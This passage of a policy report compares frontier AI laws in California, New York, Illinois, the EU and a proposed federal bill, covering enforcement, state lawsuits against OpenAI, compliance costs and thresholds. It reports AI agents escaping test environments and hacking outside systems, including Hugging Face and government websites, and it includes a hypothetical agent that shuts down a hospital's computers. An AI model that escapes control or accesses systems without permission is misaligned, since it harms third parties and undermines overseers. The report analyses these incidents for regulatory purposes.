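They differed mainly in how they made their case. Mistral and Aleph Alpha worked through their home governments, which vote on EU laws, and argued that Europe needed its own AI industry, an argument American companies could not make for themselves. American incumbents relied more on large lobbying teams, trade associations and, from 2025, the US government. The two groups also had commercial ties. Microsoft invested in Mistral and began to sell its models in February 2024, weeks after the French government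 had fought for Mistral as an independent European competitor. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft's benefit. Mistral denied it, and it had its own reason to oppose the duties, because it expected to build larger models itself.

Mistral opposed strict duties above a high threshold, although the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests it might have done better to support them. In 2023 such duties would have fallen mostly on OpenAI and Google, while Mistral's published models were far too small to reach 10^25 operations. But a company that hopes to cross a threshold within a year or two may not welcome rules that burden only the firms already above it.

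## Which level is strictest, on paper and in enforcement

The European Union's AI law allows far larger fines on frontier developers than any American state's does, and so far only the EU can use such a law to take a dangerous model off the market. But by early December 2026 the boldest enforcement had come from the attorneys general of California and Florida, who sued OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance laws that long predate frontier models.

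### One developer under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide and has spent $15 billion on AI development over the past three years. In 2028, once all of Illinois's duties are in force, it releases a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The company promised in its safety framework to test the model's hacking ability before release, but it runs the test 200 days late. Meanwhile, an agent built on the model escapes from an internal trial and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously injured. The company learns of the attack only after the hospital has recovered, so the 24-hour deadlines for imminent danger do not apply. It reports the incident 30 days after the ordinary deadline.

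The table applies each law on its own. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, but if Congress passed it as drafted, it would displace much of the three state laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Published framework and model report | The same, plus registration | Published framework and model report | Notice to the Commission, testing and risk reduction; under the Code, a report to the AI Office | Framework that meets federal minimums, registration and model report |
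| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit against the company's own framework | AI Office may test the model; the Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |
| Who can stop the model | No official | No official, on safety grounds | No official | The Commission, within the EU | The Secretary of Commerce |
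| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Probably two days under the Code | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine in this case | $2 million | $4 million | Separate limits for first and repeat violations | $1.2 billion | $230 million |

If the patient had not been injured, the company would probably have had nothing to report in California or New York, but the FRONTIER Act would still have required it to report losing control of the model.

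### Duties and checks

European law demands the most before release. The company could have avoided violating California's law by never promising the hacking test, but European law would have required it to evaluate the model whatever its own documents said. The FRONTIER Act might demand as much if the Commerce Department set strict minimum requirements for frameworks.

Outside checks are harder to rank. The Illinois auditor would find that the company had skipped the promised test, though perhaps months after the release. The EU's checks can go deeper, because the AI Office can test the model itself and the Code calls for independent evaluators. But the office must choose to use its power, and a company can decline to sign the Code. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier would judge the safeguards regularly, without anyone having to order it, which makes the federal bill stricter on this measure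 than any law in force.

For now, the European Commission has the strongest power under an AI law to stop a model. After the attack on the hospital, it could make the company restrict or withdraw the model, but only in Europe. The company could still offer it in Texas and use it internally to help design its successor. None of the state frontier laws lets an official stop the model, so the company could keep selling it in all three states unless a court intervened under some other law. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover development and internal use, and Newsom's November proposals would give California officials a similar shutdown power, but both are still proposals.

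### The largest fines

California could fine the company $1 million for the skipped test and $1 million for the late report, a total the company earns in about 26 minutes. New York's limit would be $4 million if its courts treated the late report as a repeat violation. Each failure counts once in these totals. SB 53 leaves open whether a court could count each day separately, which would raise California's maximum to $230 million.

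The FRONTIER Act treats each day as a new violation, so the 200 days without the test and the 30 days without the report come to 230 violations at $1 million each, or $230 million. In Europe, a fine of 3% of $40 billion in annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

The European fine is larger only because the company is so big. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would face at most $60 million in Europe for the same conduct, against $230 million under the federal bill if it was large enough to have the same duties. The two limits are equal at about $7.7 billion in revenue. A company that defied a federal emergency order would also face $10 million a day, or $1.2 billion over 120 days.

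These are all maximum penalties, which regulators seldom impose. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these AI laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

California was preparing to enforce its AI laws by November 2025, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In September 2026 he opened a formal investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and at the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

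OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. In the complaint, he dismissed the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

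IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the state's two claims. The first rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Those systems included Australian government websites, where the models allegedly reached non-public data in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

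The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the tests' social value.

Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. If most of them happened before July, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the attack surprised it. Bonta also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

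OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

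OpenAI's complaint has some support. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems in 2026. But a common practice can still be unfair or dangerous, and Bonta may pursue more than one company. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

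### What California wants, and the place of SB 53

Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 for the two combined. If it counted one violation for each of 500,000 Californians misled by a false safety statement, the maximum would be $1.25 billion per defendant, slightly more than the European fine in the invented case. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 a California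 appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

Press accounts of the complaint describe no separate claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a plaintiff can sue under the ban on "unlawful" business practices over a breach of another statute.

Bonta had good reasons to lead with the older laws. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. The state could use SB 53's ban on misleading statements only if it tied OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require that link.

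The nuisance claim looks weaker than the claim about misleading statements, because the attack hit few organisations and most of the wider harm California describes has not happened. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

California also had a financial reason to avoid suing OpenAI. AI-related investment in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit is therefore evidence that a government may confront an industry even when it depends on that industry for revenue.

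### Florida's request to halt development

Florida has no frontier law like California's, but it has asked a court for a more drastic order. In June 2026 it became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that the Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance. The suit initially concerned harm to ChatGPT's users and followed a review of chat logs from a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University.

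The two sides first fought over which court should hear the case, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Only defendants can move a suit from state to federal court, so OpenAI's side evidently preferred a federal judge.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that, while the case continues, would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists his other requests, including bans on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and on misrepresenting its safety. Uthmeier quoted AI leaders' own calls for government action against them and presented the motion as the answer to their "cry for help".

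If the judge granted the whole request, one county court would impose something close to a licensing system for OpenAI's models, which no state frontier law does. The judge seems unlikely to grant all of it, because Florida would have to argue successfully that its consumer law covers research on unreleased models in California, and the request does not make clear who would approve a model or by what standard. The narrower orders about minors and advertising fit the law better.

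OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for "the entire AI industry", not for one company. The motion was still pending in late September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and the Hindustan Times' account a month later mentions no ruling.

Other states are also pursuing OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint investigation in June, and by November at least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. Most of these cases concern children, medical advice and self-harm, so they are weak evidence of how states will treat catastrophic risk.

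### The alleged breaches of SB 53

A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of the kind of violation that SB 53 was meant to catch. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

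The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says it found no such tiers in OpenAI's reports on three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the group says does not cover loss of control.

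OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This answer is weak if the newer document promises tiers, because that is the document SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI would have a better defence if it had assigned the tiers internally, and the dispute would then be about whether its public reports summarised the assessments properly.

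If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Bonta, not the Midas Project, would have to bring the case. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI denied that too. A ruling on these complaints would show whether companies must follow their published frameworks as written, which matters more to the law's future than the size of the fine.

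### Federal and European enforcement

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers. Its existing powers over deceptive practices would let it bring a case similar to Bonta's without a new AI statute.

A day earlier, Trump and the leaders of six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CBS News described the document as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". NDTV Profit reported that it also calls for outside auditors and that Trump considered it "morally binding".

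The accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would face no fine. But if a company told customers that it followed the accord when it did not, a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive.

The federal government has used stronger powers against a frontier developer at least once, but it did so to make the company loosen its own limits on the use of its models. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts the use of its models in defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the measures in court, with mixed early results.

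The dispute shows that the federal government can use its purchases and its national-security powers over suppliers to put heavy pressure on a developer, even without a frontier law. Its demands concerned the military's freedom to use the models and did not require Anthropic to test a model or delay a release. Export controls have mainly restricted sales of advanced chips, so they bind chipmakers more directly than model developers.

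By early December, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers over frontier models for only four months. It can formally request information from a developer, and a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks its safety duties. California's SB 53 has no comparable penalty for a company that stonewalls an investigation, which helps explain why Bonta made his complaints about OpenAI's answers in a lawsuit. The AI Office prefers private dialogue, so the EU has probably done more than its visible enforcement suggests.

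### Where older laws go further

The state suits cover conduct that the frontier laws do not. A court could order OpenAI to secure its testing environments under California's general law, while SB 53 would let the company decide how secure they should be. The older general laws also apply below the frontier laws' compute and revenue thresholds, and they can cover an attack that injures nobody.

An attorney general can do much less before something goes wrong than after. The office usually learns of a danger from an accident or a whistleblower, and then has to prove the case against one company while its competitors carry on. The reports that SB 53 requires could make such cases easier, because prosecutors could compare a company's conduct with its published safety promises.

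The suits make a federal ceiling less valuable to a developer choosing where to lobby. The FRONTIER Act as drafted leaves general state laws in force, so it would probably not block either Bonta's case or Uthmeier's. OpenAI might argue that an order requiring outside approval of its models amounted to a state audit rule, but an order about misleading advertisements would be harder to object to.

OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill still before Congress, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). If companies mainly fear suits like California's, they will need something the FRONTIER Act lacks, such as the protection from liability that OpenAI briefly supported in Illinois.

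## Whether frontier rules protect incumbents from entrants

OpenAI and Anthropic support a federal bill that would regulate them, and some investors suspect that the leading laboratories want regulation to protect their lead by imposing costs that challengers cannot afford.

### The charge and the reply

David Sacks, an investor who used to advise Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He argues that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He compares a federal AI agency to the offices that license American drivers, with developers waiting for approval of their models. Vice President JD Vance is also uneasy that frontier companies are the ones asking for rules, according to Amuse on X,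 an opinion newsletter.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), both of Andreessen Horowitz, make the most careful version of the argument that frontier rules protect incumbents. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, they argue that an AI start-up may have to spend as much as a large company long before it has similar revenue. A threshold based on computation or training cost can therefore apply to it early. They estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in research, data and failed attempts. A law that counted all of this spending could put a young company over a $100 million threshold.

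Cost thresholds are also hard to apply when developers build on each other's work. DeepSeek made one small model from Meta's Llama. Appenzeller and Perault estimated that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the research behind the model at both companies cost close to $1 billion. They recommended that lawmakers use revenue instead, because a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

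Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks and another critic in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most advanced models.

Lawmakers in California and New York moved toward the revenue test that the investors wanted. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups, and the enacted law raised it to $500 million. New York's original RAISE bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and models distilled from them (trained on a larger model's knowledge) for more than $5 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The amended act uses California's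 $500 million threshold for its heavier duties.

Appenzeller and Perault had much higher thresholds in mind. They thought the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal would probably still separate start-ups from large companies. The proposal would have exempted Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026.

### Which companies the thresholds cover

For most models, outsiders have to estimate the training computation. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, identified 33 models above the European threshold by mid-2025. Where Epoch inferred the computation from test scores, its estimates are typically off by a factor of about two. The table applies the laws to models on that list, so newer models may change a company's position.

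| Company | Model and estimated training operations | California and New York | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Heavier duties, counting its owner's revenue | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Heavier duties | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 (open-weight) | None for this model | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | None | Yes |
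| Inflection | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | None | On the line |
| DeepSeek | None on the list | None | None, unless the Commission designates a model |

Mistral best shows the difference between the two systems. By Epoch's estimate, its first Large model passed 10^25 operations in early 2024, within months of the deal on the EU's AI Act that Mistral had lobbied against. The European rules therefore apply to Europe's own challenger, while California's do not. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, partly to train more powerful models, as StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026) reports. If one exceeds 10^26 operations, California will require Mistral to publish a report on it and tell the state about serious incidents. Mistral will need a safety framework only if its revenue also passes $500 million.

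Inflection, an American start-up, raised more than $1 billion in 2023 but trained its model with a tenth of the computation in California's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek built open-weight models that worried its American competitors without reaching even the European threshold. Start-ups such as Lovable, a software-building company valued at $13.3 billion, may never train a model that large.

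A start-up that adapts another company's model can become responsible for it in Europe, but only after heavy retraining. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission expects this when the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than Mistral is thought to have used for its first Large model.

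The reply to Sacks is therefore mostly right about American state law, which exempts nearly every entrant from the heavier duties. The main exception is xAI, which was founded in 2023 and soon had a very large model and a rich owner. The reply is weaker in Europe, where a company with little revenue gets no exemption if its model is large enough.

### What compliance costs

No frontier developer appears to have published how much it spends on complying with these laws. The available estimates come from people on both sides of the argument, and none measures the cost of a frontier law already in force.

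Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, criticised the RAISE bill and asked several language models how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate is $562,000. Asking chatbots is a weak way to estimate compliance time, and the bill at that point included outside audits, which lawmakers later removed.

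In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models. Those duties differ from the ones in the final Act. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate included €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million, or $1.5 million at the study's exchange rate.

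The third estimate is for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not frontier models. Germany's statistical office put the cost of getting started at about $600,000, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $500 million | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, highest first-year figure | $562,000 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.001% |
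| German statistical office, initial cost | $600,000 | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| The Future Society, per model | $1.5 million | 3.1% | 0.31% | 0.004% |

The investors are right that a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company. On any of these estimates, the company with $50 million in revenue pays 800 times as large a share of its revenue as the one with $40 billion. But the smaller company would be exempt from most of the state duties, and if it trained a frontier model, compliance would be a minor part of its budget. The Future Society estimated that a developer had to invest about €2 billion to build a model trained with 10^26 operations, so compliance added 0.07%, or about €1.4 million, which a start-up able to raise €2 billion could also raise. The cost of chips keeps far more companies out of frontier AI than compliance does.

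These estimates may be much too low because The Future Society did not include the cost of the security needed to stop a well-equipped thief from stealing a model. If the true cost were ten times its figure, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay about 3% of that revenue, a real handicap against a competitor paying 0.04%.

### The evidence from European privacy law

Critics of AI regulation often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Several economists who studied its effects on competition found that smaller or newer companies suffered.

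*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The study covers only about four months under the law, and a boom in American investment that summer would have produced the same pattern.

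In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as selling advertising and measuring audiences. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The effects had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

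The largest effects appear in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so a fall in entry also removes some future successes. The store is global and offers no clean comparison group, so other changes in the store could explain part of the result.

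The GDPR is an imperfect guide to frontier rules because it has no general exemption for small companies. It relaxes some record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 250 employees, but two people who write an app and collect users' names must follow most of the same rules as Google. California's SB 53 does not apply to those two people. The app study is therefore more relevant to laws such as Colorado's original AI Act, which covered many ordinary businesses. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article on the burden of state laws, also uses the example of bias auditing, which the frontier laws do not require.

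The other two studies are more worrying for exempt firms. Venture capitalists invest in what a start-up may become, so an exemption that ends when the company succeeds gives them only partial reassurance. The websites chose to drop small suppliers, perhaps because they trusted Google to follow the law. Business customers could likewise prefer an AI developer that has passed an audit over one that the law exempts from audits.

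### Growing past a threshold

A start-up's legal duties can change quickly. A small frontier developer could become subject to California's heavier duties just by selling control to a rich company. In Illinois, the audit duty starts in January 2028, and a developer that first qualifies as large after that will have only 90 days before it must hire an auditor, according to Levi and colleagues.

Even so, the $500 million revenue threshold is unlikely to discourage a company from growing. The Future Society estimates that crossing it would cost a developer about 0.3% of revenue, or roughly $1.5 million at the threshold. Giving up another $50 million in sales to save that amount would be a poor decision.

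As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also cross the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The American states' revenue thresholds would still protect small companies from the heavier duties. The EU has only a compute threshold, which the Commission would have to raise to keep the number of covered companies small.

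### A shortage of auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, which few firms can offer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe adding auditors quickly without lowering quality as one of the field's most urgent problems. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. This would make auditors more independent but shrink the pool of auditors at first, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

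If six qualified firms can each complete two audits a year and 15 developers need an audit, three developers must wait. The auditors will probably serve their largest clients first. Amuse on X compares this shortage to a country with three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month queue, where the lack of inspectors works like a ban.

The comparison overstates the danger under current law. A builder cannot open a bridge until it passes inspection, but no state frontier law requires a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its licensed verifiers for the very largest developers, as the newsletter acknowledges, though some smaller laboratories would need its annual audit. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough assessors and whether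 new ones can enter the market.

Delay would hurt developers more than higher prices. If scarcity tripled the €410,000 that The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay less than 0.3% of that revenue. The same company could lose a large contract while waiting six months for an audit. The newsletter suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take completed work from one assessor to another, and both ideas seem sensible.

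The shortage of auditors could also affect companies that the law exempts, if their customers require audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier audits when they buy AI. Their definition of a frontier system is one no more than a year behind the best, regardless of how much computation it used, and this would include systems from many entrants below the legal thresholds. A start-up that wanted to sell to a public hospital could then have to compete for auditors against companies with hundreds of times its revenue.

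### Responsibility for published models

Open-weight developers have the most to fear from liability. The vetoed SB 1047 would have held them responsible for many modified copies of their models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 creates no such liability. California's frontier law therefore now gives companies little reason to stop publishing model weights.

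Ordinary injury law still applies, though. Suppose a start-up publishes a model trained with 10^25 operations, and someone removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. California's frontier law does not apply, but the hospital could still sue the start-up for negligence. Courts have not settled how far a publisher is liable for such misuse, and the legal fees alone might ruin a small company. Larger laboratories that keep their models on their own computers can watch for misuse and cut off the user.

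California's voluntary audits may widen this gap. Under SB 813, a developer that passes an audit can use it as evidence in court, while an exempt start-up that could not afford one would have no similar evidence. A start-up that publishes no models would also suffer if fear of lawsuits led other developers to stop releasing the models it builds on. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, but he does not say who should pay when someone misuses one.

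### How the companies behaved

Most incumbents opposed frontier rules rather than welcoming them and fighting the exemptions, as they should have done if they wanted the rules as a barrier. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 and also called for a veto of New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. These companies could best afford the fixed costs, but they seem to have thought the rules would cost them more than they would gain from reduced competition.

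The charge fits Anthropic best, since it supported several of these laws and already did much of what they require. But its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the original RAISE bill as "a real risk to smaller companies", a complaint that a company trying to burden them would be unlikely to make. He may have mentioned small companies partly because it was a persuasive way to ask for a milder bill. Even so, lawmakers answered such complaints by widening the exemption. No leading laboratory appears to have asked publicly for a lower threshold.

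The laws could still give Anthropic an advantage over competitors of its own size. When a state requires practices that a careful laboratory already follows voluntarily, the extra cost falls on large developers that had been doing less. On this view, the likely targets are companies such as Meta and xAI, which have plenty of money to comply. That would raise rivals' costs without keeping start-ups out, and the public might gain if the safety practices work.

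The investors' conduct also raises doubts about their argument. Andreessen Horowitz asked for revenue thresholds in May 2025, and by 2026 all three state frontier laws had them. The start-up coalition linked to the firm still opposed the Illinois audits, even though companies below the threshold are exempt. Some coalition members may soon cross the threshold, but two of the firm's larger investments, OpenAI and xAI, are already above it.

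The laboratories have so far had little reason to defend the 10^26 threshold, because few start-ups are near it. If Epoch's projection is right, governments will soon have to decide whether to raise it, and a laboratory that wanted protection from entrants would then argue against raising it.

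## What safety advocates want from each level

Safety advocates often support the same bills as Anthropic, so people who suspect the company of using regulation against its competitors tend to suspect the advocates too. But several advocacy groups want states to keep more power than Anthropic has asked for, and others want governments to stop frontier AI development.

### Trading state laws for federal duties

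Some advocates would give up the state frontier laws in exchange for a strong federal one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, made the fullest case for this trade in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He thought that the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

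Bullock objected to the three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. He expected courts to judge a law by its effects, so the ban would also void laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a Texas law against developing AI systems that impersonate children while describing sexual conduct. The draft included no federal rule to replace that law.

Bullock proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal rule displaces only state rules on the same subject. For example, a federal audit requirement would replace the Illinois audits but leave the Texas ban in place. He predicted, from his own impression rather than a survey, that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral.

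The FRONTIER Act partly tested his prediction in July, because its preemption clause covers the three subjects he had named: disclosure, audits and incident reports. He called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Two people at advocacy groups also praised it. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, considered it a step in the right direction that left important issues unresolved, and Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far. Trahan's office chose these quotations, though, and people who praise the bill may still oppose its limits on the states.

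### Groups that want a federal floor

By September, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI were asking for more. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders to demand that federal law set minimum standards that states could exceed.

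Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and other groups signed a letter asking Congress to have the government, not companies, set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. They called these demands the minimum for any federal framework. Many of them also support whistleblower protections but did not include them in that minimum.

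Americans for Responsible Innovation had opposed preemption in June as well. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called the three-year freeze a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Carson also heads Public First Action, and has said in that role that preemption would be natural once Congress had passed comprehensive rules. His objection therefore seems to depend on how much federal regulation Congress offers in return.

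The Alliance for Secure AI took a similar position on the June draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, liked the focus on catastrophic risk and supported the audits, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". In August, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) urged lawmakers not to let the dispute over state authority block a federal law. Congress could do this by passing the federal duties and leaving state laws alone, but Republicans who want preemption would then have less reason to vote for the bill.

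On November 19, the day Trahan proposed her floor, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill that would let states set stricter rules. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed that it left room for her state's own safeguards.

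The Jacobs outline is close to what the coalition requested in September, but the similarity does not show which groups support it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes only the three sponsors, and Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders.

### Groups that want a halt or a ban

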